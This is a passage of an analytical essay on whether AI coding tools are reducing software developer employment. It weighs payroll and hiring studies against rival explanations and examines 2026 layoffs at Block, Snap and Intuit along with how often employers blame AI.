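Baird and colleagues relied on firms' own decisions to adopt Copilot. They matched adopters with similar firms and found no sign in share prices that adopters had better financial prospects. But a firm can plan to expand its software team before the plan shows up in its share price or past hiring. Carpanelli told Amor that early adopters tend to be more technically mature and have more resources, and that the hiring increase partly reflects this. The increase was larger at firms that used Copilot more widely.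 Carpanelli took this as a sign that the effect was real, but ambitious firms might both buy more licences and hire more engineers.

Both studies have ties to Microsoft, which owns GitHub and LinkedIn. Dillon works at Microsoft Research, Raymond has had a Microsoft Research fellowship, and Baird and colleagues work at LinkedIn and GitHub. Since the two groups reached opposite results, loyalty to Microsoft is unlikely to explain the difference. A more practical concern is that both studies relied on GitHub's customer records, which makes them hard for independent researchers to repeat.

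*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, a corporate card company, to identify when 21,559 US firms began paying for AI of any kind. Over the next two years, total headcount rose by 10.2 percent and entry-level headcount by 12 percent at the firms that spent the most on AI per employee. Headcount did not change detectably at light spenders. Heavy spenders paid an average of $33.67 per employee per month in the first three months, and light spenders $2.78, according to PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*.

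Adopters had already been growing faster before they adopted, so Kharazian and colleagues compared each one with firms that would adopt later and spend at a similar rate. This removes many of the differences between firms that buy AI and firms that don't, but each firm still chose its own starting date. A startup that has just raised money may subscribe to AI tools and hire twenty people in the same month, without either causing the other. In Raymond and Dillon's study, the variation in timing came from GitHub's schedule.

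Both results could still be right for the firms studied. Smaller, younger companies may use cheaper software development to grow, while a large, 47-year-old company may have fewer new projects to pursue. The gains in the Ramp data were concentrated in the information sector, which includes software companies.

Two other studies fit the Copilot results better. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) cites Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment fell by 9 percent at firms adopting generative AI, relative to other firms, while senior employment held up. According to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), slower hiring, rather than more separations, caused most of that fall. This study also compared firms that chose to adopt with firms that did not, so it cannot establish whether adoption caused the fall.

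Chen and Stratton, whose data run to March 2026 and include coding agents, found no significant change in employment. For engineers, however, they could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8 percent after firms adopted agents, so they could have missed the 8 percent fall that the Copilot estimates imply after one year.

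## Young software developers in employment records

The Copilot study found that large firms hired fewer junior programmers. American payroll records also show that since late 2022 the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen sharply, while the number in their late thirties and older has grown. The same has happened in other occupations where AI can do many of the tasks. Economists disagree about how much of this change AI caused, because interest rates, the end of the pandemic hiring boom, a tax change and remote work could all have hurt young workers in the same years.

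### What the payroll records cover

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analyse records from ADP, which runs the payroll for employers of more than 26 million Americans. They published the first version in August 2025 and a revision, with data up to June 2026, a year later.

When a firm joins or leaves ADP, the change would look like mass hiring or firing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore kept only firms with records for every month since January 2021, which left between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. These firms are larger than average. Their employment rose by 6.3 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice the national rate, probably because the sample leaves out firms that closed.

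About 30 percent of the workers have no recorded job title. The economists filled many of these gaps with the worker's title from another month. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, employment fell by 12 percent with the gaps filled and by 8 percent without.

The study ranks occupations by the exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues and divides them into five groups. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, a website that updates the results monthly, 38 percent of the workers are in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 6 percent are in the least exposed fifth. Software developers and computer programmers are in the most exposed fifth, along with accountants, receptionists and bank tellers.

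### Nineteen percent below their peers

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent. It rose by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no sign of widespread job losses from AI.

Young workers did much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. If the exposed group had kept pace, it would have had 110 jobs for every 100 it started with. It had 89, or 19 percent fewer. With data up to July 2025, the same calculation gave a gap of 15 percent.

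Nearly half of the 19 percent therefore comes from growth in less exposed jobs, such as home health aide, so reading it all as a fall in employment overstates the real fall by nearly double. Earlier versions of the study led with 13 percent and then 16 percent, but the three figures do not form a trend because the earlier two came from a different calculation that adjusted for changes at each firm.

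Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent in the two most exposed fifths.

The young group shrank because employers hired fewer people. Separations of young workers became less common after 2022, and they fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones. Nearly everyone who was 22 to 25 in November 2022 was also over 25 by June 2026, so the group's decline does not mean that the young developers of 2022 lost their jobs.

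The type of AI use also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of what people ask Claude to do, and found that young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people hand over whole tasks. In occupations where automating use was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower at ages 22 to 25, 4 points lower at 26 to 30 and about the same over 50. Complementary use was not linked to young workers' employment in this way.

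The decline was also sharpest in the states where people use Claude most. These results are the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce them. But they are correlations. Occupations with easily delegated tasks may include a lot of routine work that employers were already cutting, and the states that use Claude most may also have more technology companies.

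### Developers by age

Stanford's October 2026 update reports large employment declines for software developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for the next-youngest groups and growth for the rest. It charts these changes without giving percentages. *Pulling Up the Ladder* (2026), from the developer's newsletter Building in Public, uses the study's November 2025 version and puts the youngest group's decline at close to 20 percent from its late-2022 peak.

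*Canaries Dashboard* (Richardson, 2026), a post by ADP's chief economist, gives figures for the year to July 2026 that cover all occupations with high exposure, not just developers.

| Change in employment over the year to July 2026 | High exposure | Lowest exposure |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | +0.1% | +1.1% |
| Ages 22–25 | −3.0% | 0% |
| Ages 26–30 | −2.1% | +1.8% |

In July, the youngest exposed group was smaller than a year earlier for the thirty-fourth month in a row. Part of the losses at ages 26 to 30 may come from the same shortfall, since the small groups that employers hired in 2023 and 2024 are now reaching their late twenties. Employment growth has also stopped for young workers in the least exposed jobs, which suggests that some of the current weakness is unrelated to AI.

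Payroll records are better for comparing age groups than for counting developers. ADP Research reported from its payroll data that the United States had fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier, but the government's household survey shows strong growth in computing jobs over roughly the same years.

*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), by two Federal Reserve economists, uses the household survey to follow programming jobs among workers of all ages. Its "coders" are workers in occupations where programming is an important skill, including computer programmers, software developers, web developers, database administrators and some scientists. They make up 3.7 percent of US employment. The number of coders grew by about 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT was released and about 1 percent a year afterwards. In industries where coders are more than a tenth of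 the staff, growth fell from about 6 percent a year to roughly zero.

Crane and Soto tested whether coder employment was weak only because coders worked in industries that were doing badly. They calculated how many coders there would have been if coders' share of each industry's workforce had stayed constant. A fall in sales should shrink an industry's whole staff and leave that share about the same, while a tool that replaces coders should reduce it. After ChatGPT's release, the actual number of coders fell behind the calculated number. They estimate that something specific to the occupation lowered its growth by about 3 percentage points a year, which over three years would leave about 9 percent fewer coders than there would otherwise have been.

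This method would wrongly attribute the slowdown to the occupation if companies had hired too many coders in particular during the pandemic and then stopped. In early 2026, the number of coders was also still fairly close to its 2016 to 2019 trend, so part of the slowdown may be a return to normal.

### How much the gap shrinks under scrutiny

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as correlations and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. They tested how much the gap depends on other differences between occupations. The table compares employment growth at ages 22 to 25 in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, using firms with records since 2018.

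| Adjusted for | Gap in growth, percentage points | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap. This may be because young graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, so the best estimate is a range of about 9 to 18 points. Education probably does not explain the whole gap, because in occupations where few workers have degrees, employment of young people also fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed.

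National surveys show a smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in the ADP data and about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with a plausible range that includes zero. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ mostly in education, health and public administration, where recent changes to the survey's population weights account for part of the discrepancy. About a third of coders work in computer systems design, which is a professional service, so the discrepancy matters less for developers than for young workers in general.

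In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revision, the economists add that their estimates have become more sensitive to the method when they adjust for changes in each firm's overall hiring. They do not consider any single study, including their own, definitive.

### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates discourage companies from paying developers for projects that won't earn money for years. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites two papers that found hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall after the first rate rises and before ChatGPT's release.

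Interest rates are a good explanation for how the slump began but a poor one for why it has lasted. The gap between young workers who are more and less exposed to AI kept widening after rates stabilised and began to fall. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates still leaves the gap at 18 points, because the most sensitive occupations, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. But this adjustment is a weak test for software, because the sensitivity scores are based on rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflect industries that make goods.

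According to the dashboard, the decline in exposed occupations becomes statistically clear only in 2024 with the fullest set of adjustments, and causes other than AI probably explain the earlier fall. That timing makes sense, because the AI of 2022 could not do much of a junior developer's job.

A related explanation is that young people are struggling because employers in general are neither hiring nor dismissing many workers. Lichtenberg (2026) attributes this view to Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment company Apollo, in the Fortune article *'It's not going away'*. In such a market, a 45-year-old developer can stay in their current job, but a graduate needs someone to hire them. Jobs exposed to AI more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later, and a hiring freeze would affect 22- to 25-year-olds more in those jobs. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues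 found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, so a general freeze probably explains only part of it.

### Pandemic over-hiring

Office workers mostly kept their jobs in 2020, while many restaurants and shops laid people off. By the middle of that year, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had gained about 13 points on the least exposed fifth, compared with 2018 and 2019. That lead had disappeared by November 2022. The most exposed fifth has since fallen about 17 points behind, although the decline should have stopped in November 2022 if companies had only been correcting a pandemic boom.

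Removing all computer occupations from the data barely changes the gap, and removing technology firms reduces it from 19 to 17 points. These tests use the firms with records since 2021, for which the unadjusted gap is slightly larger. The results show that over-hiring at technology companies did not cause the decline in other exposed jobs, such as customer service. The results are not evidence about young developers, because the test excludes them.

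Over-hiring is a more convincing explanation for developers than for the other exposed occupations. Technical hiring boomed in 2021, and the slump that followed also hit firms that never bought Copilot. A company with too many developers would stop recruiting graduates first. But hiring turned down more than four years ago, and people hired in the boom have had time to leave. The number of older developers was also still growing in October 2026, which would be odd if companies had too many, though part of that growth comes from people getting older.

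### The tax treatment of software

Until 2022, a US company could deduct the full cost of developing software from its taxable income in the year it spent the money. From that year, a 2017 tax law required it to spread the deduction over five years for work done in the United States. A startup that earned $1 million and paid it all to American developers could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it owed tax on $900,000 of profit it did not have. The change made developers more expensive, especially for young companies with little cash.

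Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the tax rule cannot explain their results, since the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. As with over-hiring, this rules out the tax rule as the cause of the wider pattern, but not as a cause of the fall in young developers' employment.

The tax rule also covered experienced developers' salaries, so it does not explain the difference between age groups unless companies responded mainly by freezing recruitment. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in July 2025. If the tax rule had been the main cause, prospects for young workers should then have started to improve, at least in software. Instead, the shortfall in the wider exposed group grew from 15 to 19 percent over the following year, and the dashboard still shows large declines for young developers.

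### Remote work

Junior developers learn a lot by sitting near more experienced colleagues. If they learn less at home, employers may prefer to recruit people who are already trained. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) cites a study by Lambert and Schindler in which the junior share of hiring fell in AI-exposed jobs, but exposure to remote work accounted for the fall.

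The payroll data do not support such a strong conclusion, since adjusting for remote work reduces the gap only from 18 to 15 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also repeated Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and judged seniority by role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used ADP payroll data and judged it by age.

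Among jobs that people cannot do from home, young workers' employment also grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher, so remote work cannot be the only cause. Receptionists, file clerks and bank tellers, for example, work on site and have high exposure.

The effects of remote work and AI are much harder to separate in software, because developers can do nearly all their work from home and AI can do a lot of it. Firms that adopted remote work also tended to adopt AI sooner, according to research that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. The two causes may also reinforce each other, since a manager who finds it hard to train a junior over video calls has more reason to give the junior's tasks to an AI agent.

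### Studies that found little or no effect

The strongest evidence against AI as the cause comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard linked workers' survey answers about AI chatbots to government records of their pay and hours. Two years after adoption, they found no effect on either and could rule out effects larger than 2 percent. The result also held for early-career jobs and for workplaces that had invested heavily in chatbots.

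Humlum and Vestergaard's later paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), reports that most employers in exposed occupations had begun chatbot initiatives and that workers said the tools made them more productive. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the paper also found the same age pattern in Denmark as in the United States, with young people losing ground in exposed occupations. But the losses were unrelated to whether an employer encouraged staff to use AI. If AI were the cause, firms that encouraged its use should have cut back more.

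The Danish results may not rule out AI as a cause of the losses. Staff use chatbots whether or not their employer encourages it, and managers who expect AI to improve may delay hiring before their firm adopts it. Encouraging chatbot use is also a much smaller step than giving work to a coding agent, and the results cover the first two years, before agents were widely used. But these points are not evidence that AI did cause the losses. Humlum expects the effects to take time, and said that the changes "have not yet surfaced in workers’ paychecks".

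The studies also measure different people. Data on pay and hours cover workers who have jobs, while the American job losses affect people who were not hired. Reduced hiring would lower a workplace's total hours only slightly, because juniors work a small share of them.

In US household survey data, the Budget Lab at Yale University found almost no relationship between an occupation's AI exposure and changes in its total employment. This is compatible with the payroll study because the affected group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in the ADP sample in November 2022, and about 57 percent of them were in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. An 11 percent fall in that group removes less than half a percent of all jobs, which would barely change a national total. The household survey also includes too few young people in each occupation to measure their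 employment separately with any precision.

Government records from employers give mixed results. Tucker, of the Census Bureau, found that early-career hiring fell in exposed industries just after ChatGPT's release, though some of the decline may have started earlier. Johnston and Makridis found that more exposed sectors gained jobs up to 2024. These findings are compatible because a growing software industry can employ more people in total while hiring fewer graduates.

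### Graduates and enrolment

Many of the young people missing from the payrolls are recent graduates. In *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas study, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) found that fewer young people were moving directly from outside the workforce into jobs highly exposed to AI. Layoffs and low job-finding rates among the unemployed contributed much less to the drop in employment.

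Unemployment rates cover only people who are working or looking for work, so they can miss much of the difficulty computing graduates have in finding jobs. A computing student who sees few openings and stays on for a master's degree without looking for work is not counted as unemployed, and neither is one who gives up the search.

Many of today's graduates chose computing before ChatGPT existed, much as the class of 2002 chose it during the internet boom. Students who avoided computing because of the dot-com crash missed the recovery that followed.

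Gorelik sees student interest falling again. If enrolment falls too, the number of graduates will start to drop towards the end of the decade. Those who remain would face less competition for each opening. The employment records would also become harder to interpret, because a drop in the number of young developers could then reflect fewer applicants as well as fewer openings. The supply of graduates probably explains little of the drop so far, because most people who graduated by mid-2026 had enrolled before the job market worsened.

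### Who will replace today's experienced developers

Most experienced developers started out fixing small bugs and writing routine features while a senior colleague corrected them. Some argue that if AI agents do that work and companies hire fewer junior developers, there will be too few experienced ones in ten or fifteen years.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer some support for the idea that experience protects workers. They distinguish what people can learn from books and written procedures from what they can learn only through practice. Young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on the first kind of knowledge, while experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on the second. The gain for experienced workers remained after adjusting for education, but the loss for young workers did not. For a developer, knowledge from practice might mean recognising which part of a twenty-year-old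 claims system will break when someone changes it.

If employers hired fewer juniors, a shortage of experienced developers would develop slowly. Suppose there are 1,000 experienced developers, 4.5 percent of them leave each year, as in the official replacement figures, and 45 juniors become experienced each year and replace them. Employers then permanently cut junior hiring by 20 percent. If juniors take five years to become experienced, the number of experienced developers stays the same for five years. After that, only 36 juniors become experienced each year. Ten years later there are about 926 experienced developers, 7 percent fewer than at the start.

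Companies would therefore have plenty of time to notice, but they would need to act about five years before they wanted the people. Whether 7 percent fewer would be a shortage depends on how many experienced developers companies need by then. If agents learn to design systems and review code reliably, there could still be too many developers. It is fairly safe to forecast fewer experienced developers, but a shortage is likely only if AI stays weak at senior work for another fifteen years.

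No single company has a strong reason to prevent a shortage of experienced developers, because training a junior takes up a senior developer's time and the junior may then leave for a competitor. Before AI, juniors partly made up for this by doing routine work that the company needed anyway. If an agent does that work more cheaply, the company no longer gets this benefit from training juniors.

The juniors who are hired may also get different work. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* finds from the tasks listed in US job advertisements that employers have been rewriting junior jobs as well as advertising fewer of those exposed to AI. A new developer might spend more time talking to users and checking code written by AI agents. That could be good preparation for senior work, but it is hard to spot errors in a kind of program one has never written.

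The evidence on how AI affects learning is thin and comes mostly from students. A Stanford review found 1,686 papers on the subject, but only 52 could test cause and effect, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026). Students generally learned more when AI explained things or set practice exercises than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. For a junior developer, the closest equivalents are asking an assistant why a test fails and telling an agent to fix it.

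A junior with a deadline has good reason to hand a bug to an agent, which is usually quicker. Employers can add to the pressure. At the firm that told its engineers to double their pull requests, a junior who spent an afternoon working out a bug by hand would have fallen behind one who let an agent fix it. Colleagues there were also commenting on a smaller share of each new developer's changes.

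## Layoffs and hiring at companies that say AI writes their code

AI seems to have affected programmers mostly through reduced hiring, but in 2026 several companies laid off thousands of people at once, and some chief executives, including those of Block and Snap, credited AI. Intuit's chief executive denied that AI had anything to do with its cuts, though many reporters assumed it had. All three companies had other reasons to shrink, and only Block offers much evidence that AI also let it manage with fewer developers.

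| | Block | Snap | Intuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced in 2026 | February 26 | April 15 | May 20 |
| Jobs cut | over 4,000 | about 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| Share of staff | over 40% | 16% of full-time staff | 17% |
| Main reason given | AI lets smaller teams do more | lower costs, made possible partly by AI | too many layers of management |
| Finances | quarterly gross profit up 24% | a loss every year since 2017 | quarterly revenue up 10% |

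### Block

Block owns Square, a card payment service for shops, and Cash App, a money transfer app. Its co-founder Jack Dorsey told shareholders that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company" (Kurtenbach, 2026). Block's shares rose more than 20 percent before the market opened the next day.

Block had already been shrinking for two years. A critic quoted by The American Bazaar (2026) said it grew from 3,900 employees at the end of 2019 to 12,500 at the end of 2022. According to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, it reached 13,000 in late 2023, then cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025. Weeks before the big layoff, it was preparing to cut up to 10 percent of its staff (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026). Dorsey had not blamed AI for any of the earlier rounds, according to DL News (2026). He admitted that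 Block "over-hired during COVID" but said he had corrected this in mid-2024.

Block's gross profit was growing by 24 percent, though its share price had lagged, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor describe the company as under massive financial pressure, which seems too strong given that growth.

Amrita Ahuja, who runs finance and operations at Block, told Fortune that AI tools had made engineers about 40 percent more productive since September 2025 (Estrada, 2026, *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*). Even if that is right, it would let Block do the same work with 29 percent fewer engineers, and the company cut more than 40 percent of its whole staff, including people who never write code. To keep doing the same work, it would have needed a gain of about 67 percent in every department.

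Ahuja also pointed to gross profit per employee, which was about $1 million in 2025 and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets. But cutting staff raises this figure even if gross profit stays the same. Block now expects a gross profit of $12.63 billion for 2026, which is $2.1 million per employee with a staff of 6,000 and would have been $1.26 million with 10,000. About three-quarters of the expected rise therefore comes from the layoff.

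Ahuja's better argument is that gross profit per employee stayed at about $500,000 while the company grew from a few thousand people to 13,000, which suggests the business had grown as fast as the staff. But Dorsey had written at the time that the company's growth had "far outpaced" that of its business. Some employees also doubted the productivity claims. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Naoko Takeda, a data scientist at Cash App, who saw "very limited gains in productivity" from AI and quit despite being offered a 75 percent raise.

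Block has since managed with far fewer people. Dorsey said in August that it was developing and shipping products faster than before (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). In the third quarter, gross profit was 22 percent higher than a year earlier, while spending on product development was 11 percent lower, at $636 million, according to the Taiwanese news report *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (商傳媒, 2026). Block does not seem to have regretted the cuts much. *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (Business Today, 2026) counted about four people who returned within weeks, one of whom Block had dismissed through a "clerical error".

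This is some evidence that Block needs fewer developers than it used to, but an overstaffed company could have got similar results without AI. Growth in gross profit is also a poor measure of the software teams' performance, since 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) credits the rise in operating income almost entirely to Cash App's lending business. Product development spending fell much less than headcount, so Block may have spared its engineers or raised the pay of those who stayed. Dorsey also has a commercial reason to credit AI, because Block has begun selling its internal AI tools to other companies as Builderlab.

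In February Dorsey argued for one large layoff, saying that repeated rounds destroy morale and trust. In November Block cut jobs again, this time an undisclosed number in customer support, risk and training operations. In its notice to staff, the company mentioned "better tools to handle routine tasks" but did not name AI. *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026), from the Spanish news site Qué!, reports that by December Dorsey was explaining the February layoff as a way to remove bosses and a chain of command that slowed down information.

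### Snap

Narayanan and Kapoor write that Evan Spiegel, chief executive of Snap, the maker of the messaging app Snapchat, mainly blamed AI for the company's layoffs and said that AI generated 65 percent of its new code. His memo to staff, *Organizational Changes at Snap* (Spiegel, 2026), is more cautious. It begins with the need for profitable growth and a plan to cut yearly costs by more than $500 million, and later cites AI as a reason to think that smaller teams can cope.

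Pressure to cut jobs at Snap came partly from Irenic Capital Management, an investment firm. It had publicly campaigned for Snap to eliminate about 1,000 jobs, almost exactly the number Snap then cut, according to The Next Web's *Snap cuts 1,000 jobs as Spiegel bets AI can do the work* (2026). Snap's shares had lost about a third of their value during the year, and they rose about 8 percent on news of the layoffs.

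The 65 percent figure could in principle justify a cut of this size among programmers. Coding takes about 30 percent of an engineer's week, so the figure implies a saving of at most about 20 percent of their time. But Snap also cut people in other roles. About 150 of the jobs were in its augmented reality division and covered many kinds of work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a company replacing people with AI would cut programmers throughout the business instead of concentrating the cuts in one unit.

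Snap also closed more than 300 open positions, roughly one for every three employees it laid off.

### Intuit

Intuit, which makes the tax program TurboTax and the accounting program QuickBooks, announced its cuts alongside deals with Anthropic and OpenAI, and many reports linked them. Chief executive Sasan Goodarzi told investors "This was not about AI" (The Stack, *Not about AI*) and blamed an excess of middle managers. The company closed its offices in Reno and Woodland Hills and expected to spend $300 million to $340 million on the restructuring (CPA Practice Advisor, *Intuit*).

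Fortune (2026) reports that Intuit beat its own forecasts for the quarter and raised its outlook for the year. When it cut about 1,800 people in 2024 as part of a shift towards AI, Goodarzi wrote that the company did not "do layoffs to cut costs". Human Resources Director's *Intuit slashes staff, signs deals with Anthropic and Open AI* (2026) describes that statement as hard to reconcile with the new cuts.

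Goodarzi's denial is more believable than the usual claim that AI caused the layoffs, because investors often reward companies that make that claim. AI could still have contributed, however. He said the cuts targeted "coordination-heavy roles", and a company that needs fewer people to build each product also needs fewer people to coordinate them. The same could be true of the managers Dorsey removed at Block. But Intuit gave no sign that its product teams had shrunk first, so ordinary bureaucracy is the simpler explanation.

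### How often employers blame AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks the layoffs that US employers announce and the reasons they give. The table combines the company's figures from Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) and CME Group (2026).

| Period | Cuts blamed on AI | Share of all announced cuts |
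|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |

Job cuts attributed to AI rose by 160 percent between the two years. AI's share of all cuts rose even faster because the total fell by 41 percent. More than half of that fall came from government, where announced cuts dropped by 92 percent after a wave in 2025, based on figures in Blumenfeld (2026), *Challenger Report*.

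The monthly swings in layoffs attributed to AI must come from a few large employers and how they explain their plans, since the usefulness of AI tools did not fall thirtyfold between May and October. Some of those plans also span several years. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, citing AI as one reason.

These figures include workers in all occupations. Technology companies probably made most of the cuts that employers blamed on AI in May, but consumer goods makers and insurers accounted for much of November's increase. Even if all 142,393 people had worked in computing, they would have made up about 2 percent of the 6.3 million Americans who work in the field full time. In a typical year, about 4.5 percent of developers retire or change careers, which is twice that share.

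Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour data company Lightcast, says mass replacement of workers by AI does not show up in employment data, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Such data would miss a small effect, but they make it unlikely that AI is replacing workers on the scale some headlines suggest.

### Why employers overstate AI's role

A chief executive looks better blaming layoffs on AI than admitting to having hired too many people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has accused companies of "AI washing", or blaming AI for layoffs that have nothing to do with it. In a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59 percent of US hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it was received better than citing financial trouble. The survey comes from a résumé-template website, so the exact percentage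 deserves little weight, but the managers had little reason to invent such an unflattering admission.

Narayanan and Kapoor also quote J. P. Gownder, an analyst at the research company Forrester. When Gownder asks companies planning AI layoffs whether they have a tested AI system ready to do the work, nine out of ten say no.

In January 2026, the Harvard Business Review published a survey of more than 1,000 executives worldwide. Only 2 percent had made large job cuts because of AI already in use, while 21 percent had made large cuts in anticipation of AI and another 39 percent had made small or moderate cuts in anticipation of it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that executives have fallen for misleading stories about AI replacing workers.

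People laid off in anticipation of AI have still lost their jobs because of it. The survey shows that executives' beliefs about the tools affect current employment far more than the tools' performance does. That would also explain why the Copilot study found a bigger drop in hiring than coding assistants seemed to justify. Companies should have to rehire if the tools disappoint, but if agents improve quickly enough, the early cuts will have been only premature.

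There are some signs of rehiring. Tech Jack Solutions describes a February 2026 survey of about 600 human resources staff by Careerminds, another company that helps dismissed workers. About 52 percent said their organisation had rehired within six months for positions it had eliminated, and about a third said it had lost critical skills in layoffs linked to AI. An organisation can refill some positions and still have a smaller staff, so this does not mean that half of the cuts failed. At Block, four of the more than 4,000 people laid off came back.

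### What New York's layoff notices can show

US law requires employers to give notice of plant closings and large layoffs. In March 2025 New York became the first state to add a box to its notice form for employers to tick if AI played a part. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year and none ticked it. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had ticked it, for 46 of about 25,000 workers (0.2 percent), according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Nationally, employers blamed AI for 21 percent of the job cuts they announced in 2026.

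The periods and places differ, but not by enough to explain a hundredfold gap. The gap more likely exists because the two statements have different audiences. Investors may reward a company for saying that AI made workers unnecessary. Saying so on a government form brings no benefit and could prompt questions from politicians, unions or journalists, so a company with mixed motives for its layoffs has good reason to leave the box empty.

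Companies that cut jobs in anticipation of AI can also honestly leave it empty, since no AI system has taken over the work yet. So can a company that dismisses managers because its teams have shrunk, even if they shrank because of AI.

The notices also cover only large layoffs. A company doesn't have to file one if it stops replacing programmers who leave, or closes 300 vacancies as Snap did. Research on hiring suggests that AI has reduced programming jobs mainly by reducing hiring, so the notices would miss most of the effect even if every company filled them out honestly. They are good evidence that few large layoffs in New York resulted directly from AI doing the work, but they provide almost no evidence about whether AI has reduced the number of jobs.

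### Paying for AI with salaries

AI can lead to developer layoffs even when it does none of the developers' work, because a company that spends more on AI may look for savings elsewhere. Amazon laid off 16,000 people in January 2026, which its finance chief attributed to cost reductions, according to DL News. eWeek's *Intuit Cuts 3,000 Jobs, Putting Spotlight on Tech's AI Restructuring Wave* (2026) notes that Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have all cut staff while spending billions on AI infrastructure. Meta began dismissing 8,000 people on the day Intuit announced its own cuts. Sandle's *AI revolution comes at a human cost* (2026) reports research that links almost half of technology job cuts in 2026 to AI. The share is that large because the research counts cuts connected to investment in AI as well as its use.

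At companies that only buy AI tools, the cost of the tools has a limited effect on how many developers they can afford. Even the business software firm that told its engineers to double their output was spending less than 8 percent of a typical developer's pay on Claude Code. A firm that had to take that money from a fixed salary budget could afford about 7 percent fewer developers, whether or not the tool was useful.

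The effect could be much larger at companies that build data centres, where AI spending can exceed the total cost of engineering staff. But a profitable company should keep any developer who brings in more than they cost, however much it spends on chips. AI spending reduces payroll only if the company is short of cash or its investors object to rising total costs. Either could be true at the largest technology companies, but their public statements do not show how many laid-off employees they would have kept if they had spent less on AI.

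Jobs lost in this way could return if spending on AI slowed, but jobs lost because agents do the work probably would not.

### Why AI companies are an unusual guide

Automating code has not eliminated programmers at the companies that make the AI. Claude writes more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code, a larger share than Spiegel claimed for Snap. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic each had a few hundred employees or fewer when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and each had thousands three years later. Those totals include sales, legal and other staff, but both companies recruited many engineers over the period.

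A company can automate most of its coding and still want more engineers. Other employers are unlikely to do the same, because AI companies' business has grown unusually fast. If an AI company needs three times as much software as a year ago and its engineers are twice as productive, it would need 50 percent more engineers. An insurance company with the same productivity gain that needs only 5 percent more software would need a little over half as many engineers as before.

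AI companies also have less reason to save money on engineers. They spend so much on computing power that a good engineer who makes a training run slightly more efficient can be worth many times their salary. Investors have been willing to fund hiring well ahead of profits because they expect the leading AI companies to win a very large market, which an insurer's shareholders don't expect of its claims system.

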